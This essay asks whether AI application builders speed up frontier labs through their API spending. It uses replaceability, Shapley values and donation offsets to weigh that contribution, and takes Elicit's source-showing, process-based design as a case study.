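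80,000 Hours sometimes presented a simple version of the argument as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, but later warned against using replaceability to excuse harm. It noted that most non-consequentialist theories forbid shooting someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway. It also noted that a harmful job can damage a person's character and reputation or encourage others to do the same. In 2015 the charity apologised for not clarifying its views sooner.

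Replacement continues beyond the first step, which Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls the "Iteration Effect". A person who takes a job frees the next candidate to take another, which frees someone else in turn. Suppose the example company deters a rival founder, who instead builds an AI legal assistant with an annual API bill of $5 million. If 85% of that bill would have reached the labs anyway, the legal assistant adds $750,000 a year to their revenue. This raises the example company's total contribution from $1.5 million to $2.25 million a year. If the rival leaves AI altogether, the total stays at $1.5 million.

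People can also apply the argument selectively. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre criticises MacAskill's approach, arguing that people feel wholly responsible for the good they do but share responsibility for the harm with others. It cites a writer, Allen, who claims to have spent more than three decades on Wall Street. He believes that everyone who helped turn mortgages into securities would together have to donate more than they ever earned to undo the damage. Somebody has to account for the total damage even if each of those people was replaceable.

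### Many agents and one result

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* gives a famous example of this problem. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go hungry, but each bandit can say that he took only one bean from each villager, which nobody would notice. Glover answers that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one.

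Glover's paper inspired Derek Parfit's discussion of imperceptible effects, and Parfit devised a similar case about torture. In Kagan's version, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine. Flipping one switch raises the current too little for the victim to notice, but flipping all thousand causes terrible pain. Expected value doesn't obviously help here, because no single switch seems to trigger the pain.

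Time is more like Kagan's crates than Parfit's switches, so multiplying minutes by an average value per minute is reasonable. If a lab finishes a model four minutes earlier, at 3:00 instead of 3:04, it will probably announce it on the same day. But a few such shifts will let the lab meet a deadline it would otherwise have missed, and may bring a release forward by weeks.

Replaceable builders differ from the bandits, because each bandit takes a hundred extra beans. Suppose ten similar companies each pay labs $10 million, and if any one of them closed, the other nine would pick up 90% of its business. Each company then adds only $1 million. These individual effects add up to $10 million, but the labs receive $100 million, all of which they would lose if all ten companies closed and nobody replaced them.

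There are several ways to divide a total like this. In an invented example, Alpha and Beta both make literature-review assistants, while Gamma makes hospital scheduling software and has no competitor. Alpha pays the labs $15 million a year, Beta pays $9 million and Gamma pays $6 million. If either Alpha or Beta had never existed, the other would pay $20 million, compared with the $24 million the two pay together. If none of the three had existed, the labs would receive none of this money.

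| Company | API bill | Counterfactual credit | Average share | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha | $15 million | $4 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Beta | $9 million | $4 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Gamma | $6 million | $6 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| Total | $30 million | $14 million | $30 million | $30 million |

A company's Shapley value is the amount it adds when the companies arrive one at a time, averaged over all six possible orders. Alpha adds $20 million in the three orders where it arrives before Beta and $4 million in the three where it arrives after, for an average of $12 million. Gamma adds $6 million in every order.

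Alpha's counterfactual credit measures what will change if Alpha closes and the others carry on, so it is the right number for a company deciding alone but not for companies deciding together. If Alpha and Beta both close, the labs lose $24 million, three times the sum of their separate credits.

The average share is the revenue per company. A regulator or trade association can use it to split a cost equally when nobody knows who contributed what, but it is a poor guide to action. In a rescue case that Kagan bases on Parfit, five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. Dividing the lives equally gives each rescuer credit for five, which seems to justify staying even when one of them could leave and save somebody else.

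The Shapley value is useful for dividing responsibility, or the cost of a shared remedy, according to what each company contributes. Unlike counterfactual credits, the companies' Shapley values always add up to the total. But they don't predict what happens if one company leaves, and they depend on which companies are included. If the lab is also included, without which no company could sell anything, Alpha's value falls from $12 million to $4.7 million.

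### Complicity, rules and boycotts

Some moral views don't depend on how much difference one builder makes. Budolfson quotes the philosopher Tom Regan, who held that it is wrong to buy from animal agribusiness because the industry routinely violates animals' rights. Budolfson replies that a purchase doesn't support a farm if it doesn't change the farm's revenue. This reply is weaker for API calls, because a builder often pays the lab directly. On a view like Regan's, if the lab is doing something wrong, the example company's gross payment of $10 million may matter more than the $1.5 million its existence adds.

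Bernard Williams's argument from integrity uses the example of George, who opposes chemical weapons but can get a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic person will take it. Williams thinks George's convictions give him a strong reason to refuse, even though more weapons will result. MacAskill replies that many people have no such convictions about the job, and that others misunderstand what their convictions require. Friedrich Engels hated his job in a capitalist firm, but he used it to fund Karl Marx's work. A builder who thinks AI is moving too fast is probably closer to George than to Engels, unless the product or its profits help make AI safer.

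On other views, an act is judged by what would happen if everyone did it, or by the rules that would work best if everyone followed them. Kagan thinks neither approach should appeal to people who judge an act by its own consequences. He also considers duties that belong to a group, but finds it unclear what a member should do when the group's duty conflicts with her own.

In a boycott, customers try to solve this problem by deciding jointly instead of separately. Alpha alone can reduce the labs' revenue by $4 million, but if it persuades Beta to join, they can reduce it by $24 million. Alpha's example and public statements may therefore matter more than its own API bill. Refusing to pay can also make someone's warnings about AI more credible. But the labs lose little if other companies replace Alpha and Beta. A boycott also takes effort that campaigners could put into regulation, and it deprives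 careful people of useful tools.

### Offsetting the effect

Builders who keep paying may try to compensate with donations. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, a subscriber promises $480 to GovAI and MIRI, two organisations that work on AI risk, to match two years of payments to OpenAI. The subscriber has no strong view on offsets, but thinks that offsetting a harm is much better than contributing to it and doing nothing, and that offsets help people notice the harm.

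The commenter who dismissed the $20 subscription thinks that donating $10 a year to an AI safety fund would be more than enough, which is about 4 cents per dollar of subscription. Dickens's median estimate is close to that, at 6 cents, but his mean of 87 cents is closer to the subscriber's one-for-one rule. At rates from 4 cents to $1 per dollar, the example company would donate between about $60,000 and $1.5 million a year on its $1.5 million of net frontier revenue.

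The commenter also describes a simple way to calculate an offset, which assumes that a given percentage increase in safety spending cancels the same percentage increase in capabilities spending. The company's $525,000 of extra research compute is about 0.0005% of the labs' total. If the world spends $100 million a year on AI safety, 0.0005% of that is only about $500. Oddly, this method makes the offset cheaper when the world spends less on safety, even if neglect of safety is the main reason to worry about acceleration.

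Offsets also raise the question of whether a donation undoes the harm or does a different kind of good. MacAskill observes that people normally accept carbon emissions that the emitter successfully offsets, because removing a tonne of carbon dioxide cancels the effect of emitting one. A donation to safety research doesn't make AI arrive any later. It may make the arrival less dangerous, which could be worth more than a few minutes of delay. But a donor who accepts that reasoning should also ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Funding a campaign for slower AI development would be closer to a carbon offset, though nobody has measured how many minutes of delay a dollar produces.

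## Replaceable revenue and irreplaceable design

If the example company had never built its literature-review assistant, most of its customers would have used a rival's, and the labs would still have received most of the API revenue. But the rival's product might not have shown the passage behind each claim or let users decide which studies to include, so a product's revenue can be replaceable even if its design isn't.

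This gives careful builders a defence. If r is close to 1, the company adds almost no acceleration, and its customers get a better product than they would have had otherwise. The defence can be sound, but only if the builder measures harms and benefits against the same baseline.

### One baseline for harms and benefits

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, the assistant carries out a million reviews a year at an API cost of $10 each. Without it, customers would have done 85% of those reviews with rival assistants, at the same API cost, and 15% by hand. The company's assistant and its rivals all save two hours per review. Serious errors survive in 3% of the company's reviews, 5% of rivals' reviews and 2% of reviews done by hand. The company's rate is lower than its rivals' because its users can check the source of each claim.

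| Effect per year | Compared with a world without such assistants | Compared with a world with rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue added for the labs | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| Hours saved | 2 million | 300,000 |
| Serious errors avoided | −10,000 | 15,500 |

A builder who takes numbers from both columns fails the consistency test, for example by claiming to save 2 million hours while adding only $1.5 million to the labs' revenue. If rivals would have supplied most of the revenue, they would also have saved most of the hours. The same reasoning doesn't apply to errors, because the rivals would have made more of them.

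In general, the counterfactual benefit is N(u − d × u′), where N is the number of uses and d is the share of them that rivals would have served. The benefit per use, compared with doing the job without AI, is u for this product and u′ for a rival's. When the two products are equally good, the counterfactual benefit shrinks by the same proportion as the revenue. When d is close to 1, nearly all of it comes from the difference in design.

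Not every builder can be more careful than its rivals, although many presumably think they are. A builder can test whether showing source passages by default reduces errors by randomly choosing which users get that default and having experts count the errors in both groups' finished reviews.

### The dispute over human feedback

Habryka accused safety researchers of failing this kind of test. He had spent two years arguing with people about whether RLHF, the training method used for ChatGPT, would make AI more profitable. At the time, they defended their work by saying that it mattered and might well not happen without them. He therefore objected when defenders of the research later emphasised how replaceable it was.

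Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually. Doing it earlier let researchers start sooner on what came next, and steered them towards a cleaner, more flexible method than the improvised alternatives. His team did the work before it was commercially important, and he thought companies would have done it once it was.

This reply can pass the test. Suppose safety researchers develop a method four years before companies would have, and models only become good enough to sell with it at the end of those four years. Safety research gets the method four years early, but the commercial products arrive when they would have anyway. If companies would have needed a fifth year, the products arrive a year early, and the researchers have to count that against their work. Habryka had some evidence for this second case, since hardly any other lab had its own RLHF process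 when ChatGPT came out.

The value of a head start also depends on how people use it. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later, so researchers could have waited and spent the time on something else. He had expected techniques such as debate between models to become interesting at a model size that turned out to be about a hundred times too small.

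### When an early lead matters

Appendix 2 of the Forethought appendices covers the same problem for applications. Market forces may fill the best opportunities before a careful builder gets to them. If the builder pushes an application ahead, other investors may put their money elsewhere until the application is no further along than it would have been anyway. Later AI may also make the builder's work trivial to repeat, or make it irrelevant, as deep learning did to older translation software.

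An early lead can still matter if it lasts or comes at a critical time. Markets may take a year or two to adjust, and a lead may compound, because a better tool can help people build the next one. In a podcast about the same work, Vaintrob gives the example of software for negotiating treaties that would by default get its next improvement in a month. If AI is advancing very fast, that improvement could be large, and having it a month sooner could matter a great deal.

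For the example company, a six-month lead over rivals would prevent about 7,750 serious errors. Most of these might do little harm in an ordinary year, but during a pandemic a single error in a review that doctors rely on could lead to many deaths.

The appendix recommends work that the market rewards poorly, or work that AI will be slow to automate because the work needs human input or biological experiments. It also favours general resources, such as good datasets, over software built around one model. For example, a literature-review company's collection of expert-checked reviews would probably stay useful for years, while instructions written for one model might be useless after the next release.

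### Profitable, unprofitable and overlooked designs

How far a design spreads depends largely on whether it makes money. If showing sources wins customers, rivals will soon do it too, and may already be working on it, so the company brings the feature forward by only a few months. But those months can matter more than the company's own sales. Suppose rivals carry out 19 million reviews a year and add source passages three months earlier because of the company's example. If this cuts their error rate from 5% to 3%, they avoid 95,000 errors in those three months, compared with 15,500 avoided in a year of the company's own reviews.

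Under the consistency test, a builder that takes credit for the errors its rivals avoid also has to count any extra revenue those rivals bring the labs. If source passages also make researchers trust AI more, the rivals may gain customers. Their API bills total $190 million a year, so 5% more business for three months would bring the labs about $2.4 million, more than the company itself adds in a year.

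A design that loses money won't be widely used. If checking sources makes the assistant so slow that nine in ten customers leave for something faster, the company avoids about 1,550 errors a year instead of 15,500, and rivals have no reason to copy the design. A charity could keep the product going for the people who want it, but the product would have little influence on everyone else.

The most promising designs are ones that users would value but companies have overlooked. Rivals must be slow to find such a design themselves but quick to adopt it once they see it work. Ought wanted Elicit to influence others this way, as an "existence proof" of a better way to do complex tasks. It hoped they would adopt the approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". But the more obviously a design serves rivals' interests, the sooner they would have found it without help.

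Companies could plausibly overlook source passages. A customer notices a slow answer immediately but may never learn that a review contained a serious error, so sales figures would understate the passages' value. A builder that measures errors directly could discover that value before its rivals do, and publishing the results would help those rivals justify the feature.

Careful design can also change how much money reaches the labs. Cautious customers, such as hospitals, might refuse to use AI unless they could check its sources, so the source checking that makes the design valuable could also make the revenue less replaceable. If 30% of the company's reviews came from people who would otherwise have worked by hand, r would fall from 0.85 to 0.7, and the middle estimate of the time shift would double to about four minutes.

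Careful design can also reduce the labs' revenue, because splitting a review into easily checked steps lets smaller models do some of them. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports that Elicit gradually replaced some of OpenAI's models with cheaper open-source ones that were almost as good.

### How often someone else has the same idea

Simultaneous inventions such as the telephone suggest that if one builder didn't produce a good design, someone else soon would. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that several people were nearly always working on famous inventions at about the same time. Michaël Bikard looked for scientific papers that later authors regularly cite together and found pairs that report the same discovery.

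According to Brooke in the London Review of Books, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and thought that discoveries with a single discoverer were "merely forestalled multiples", meaning that others would have made them if the discoverer had not got there first.

Attempts to measure the rate of independent discovery give much lower numbers. Clancy's article *How common is independent discovery?* concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, but less common for other ideas. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Clancy tentatively estimates that 2% to 3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade. The evidence on inventions varies a lot between studies.

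Taken literally, 8% per decade implies that someone else would take about 120 years, on average, to have the idea. That is hard to believe for a feature in a market with several competitors. Merton's argument explains part of the gap. Once an invention is public, people have little reason to invent it again, so reinvention is less common than it would have been if the original inventor had done nothing.

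Clancy's distinction also applies to the argument about profitability. Many companies will look for a feature that will obviously sell, while fewer will look for one whose value isn't yet clear.

However, a rival can know for years that readers may want to check a source and still not make source-checking a default feature, because it costs money or makes the screen look crowded. We can therefore learn little from evidence on simultaneous invention about the design choices that may matter most in a literature-review assistant.

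### Dominant designs and lock-in

A design choice can last much longer if it becomes a standard. In the 1970s, James Utterback and William Abernathy described how a new industry often begins with many competing designs. Once one design becomes dominant, companies turn from experimenting with the product to making it more cheaply. A builder therefore has the most influence before a dominant design emerges.

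The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance can determine which design wins. In a simple version of his model, customers choose between designs A and B one at a time, in random order. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half do the reverse. Each earlier customer adds 0.1 to the value of the design they chose, perhaps because more people can share files or give advice. Once A is more than 20 customers ahead, even those who would otherwise prefer B choose A, and B never gains another customer. If B would have improved faster with use, the market ends up with the worse design.

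Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept QWERTY in use after better layouts became available.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the use of the QWERTY keyboard as an example of lock-in. They found that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor, and that August Dvorak appeared to have been involved in a navy study that favoured it. A later government study found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that if a standard is much worse than an alternative, someone can make money by helping people switch. Lock-in may still happen, but a standard's survival isn't enough to show that customers are stuck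 with an inferior design.

A literature-review assistant has less potential for lock-in than a keyboard. One researcher gains little from others using the same assistant, and Elicit's users could export their tables to a spreadsheet in 2023. Habits and shared rules may be stronger sources of lock-in. If journals required authors to give the exact passage behind each AI-extracted result, every assistant would have to provide those passages. Vaintrob suggests another route, in which a benchmark measures how much better informed people are after using an AI tool, and companies might compete for the best score.

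### What Elicit set out to do differently

Ought built Elicit partly to test a way of making AI safer. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* contrasts outcome-based systems, which learn from whether their final results look good, with process-based systems, which consist of steps that people understand and supervise directly. To decide whether a study was double-blind, for example, Elicit might check separately whether the participants and the researchers knew who was receiving the treatment. It could break down the question about participants until a model only had to decide whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo.

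By early 2022, this approach let users see which parts of a paper Elicit had used for an answer. Elicit also looked for papers that reached different conclusions, and it didn't rank papers higher for being cited. Byun and Stuhlmüller wrote at the time that Elicit was the only research assistant using large language models like GPT-3.

Ought hoped to influence the whole field as well as Elicit's users. It expected both process-based and outcome-based systems to be hard to abandon once companies had adopted them. It thought this was especially true of outcome-based systems, because training a whole system for better results makes it less clear what each part does. Ought admitted that outcome-based systems had usually won in the past. But if early advanced AI caused trouble, it thought people would switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, provided that someone had already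 learned to build good ones. Learning to build them before they were needed could therefore be valuable even if Elicit stayed small. Labs have since made heavy use of training that rewards correct final answers, so Ought's approach hasn't become the standard.

### What Ought said about speeding up AI

Ought expected Elicit to reduce existential risk overall, because it thought the benefits of better thinking about risk and of moving the field towards safer methods would outweigh any contribution to AI capabilities. It also said it would be surprising if Elicit advanced capabilities much compared with organisations that were trying to do so. It promised to monitor how people used Elicit and to adjust its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits.

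Ought didn't count Elicit's benefits in full while discounting its effect on capabilities for replaceability, so this argument passes the consistency test. However, in a comment on *The plan for Elicit*, a user wrote that Elicit felt far more useful for general machine-learning research than for alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The user had nearly given up on it for alignment after a few searches found nothing, and thought Elicit didn't cover the forums where much of that research appears. An assistant's design also includes the choice of texts it searches. Adding those forums would have helped safety researchers without necessarily changing the API bill much.

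Ought did argue from replaceability when asked whether Elicit would help people find one-sided evidence. It replied that Elicit might give people who wanted such evidence a slight advantage at first, but probably wouldn't help them more than other language-model search tools in the longer term. For people who ended up with one-sided evidence by accident, Ought pointed to Elicit's search for contrary papers. The two answers are consistent if rivals would have offered the same general search but not the search for contrary papers.

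### Whether later assistants copied Elicit

Elicit's most popular feature seems to have been its table, in which each row is a paper and each column is a detail such as the number of participants. Tay called it a "killer feature". By August 2023, a rival, SciSpace, had a similar table, including user-defined columns. Tay (2023), in *Scispace*, considered it a big drawback that SciSpace couldn't show which sentences it had used to generate an answer. This made its table harder to check than Elicit's.

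SciSpace may have copied the table from Elicit, which had it first. But Tay's supervisor taught him to make such tables by hand when he was an undergraduate, and he says supervisors commonly ask for them. Anyone who set out to automate literature reviews could have thought of automating the table.

Others also developed ways to show source passages. DeepMind researchers published a method for backing up a model's answers with verified quotes in March 2022. According to the UBC Wiki, many, if not all, AI-powered search tools now retrieve documents before generating an answer. These tools can therefore show sources, though they may show only a list of papers rather than the exact passages. Given this work, rivals would probably have started showing sources soon even if Elicit had never existed.

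Elicit offered tables at most about a year and a half before SciSpace did, and for most of that time few people used Elicit. It had about 1,500 monthly users in early 2022 and about 10,000 that August. Elicit's *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed* later reported that over 2 million researchers had used it, so most of them probably arrived after a rival already offered a similar table.

Elicit's search for contrary papers and its decision not to favour highly cited ones may be harder to replace. Many users want a quick answer and trust well-known papers, so rivals have less commercial reason to make the same choices. To test whether these choices made a lasting difference, someone could run the same questions through Elicit and its current rivals and compare how often each shows evidence against its own answer.
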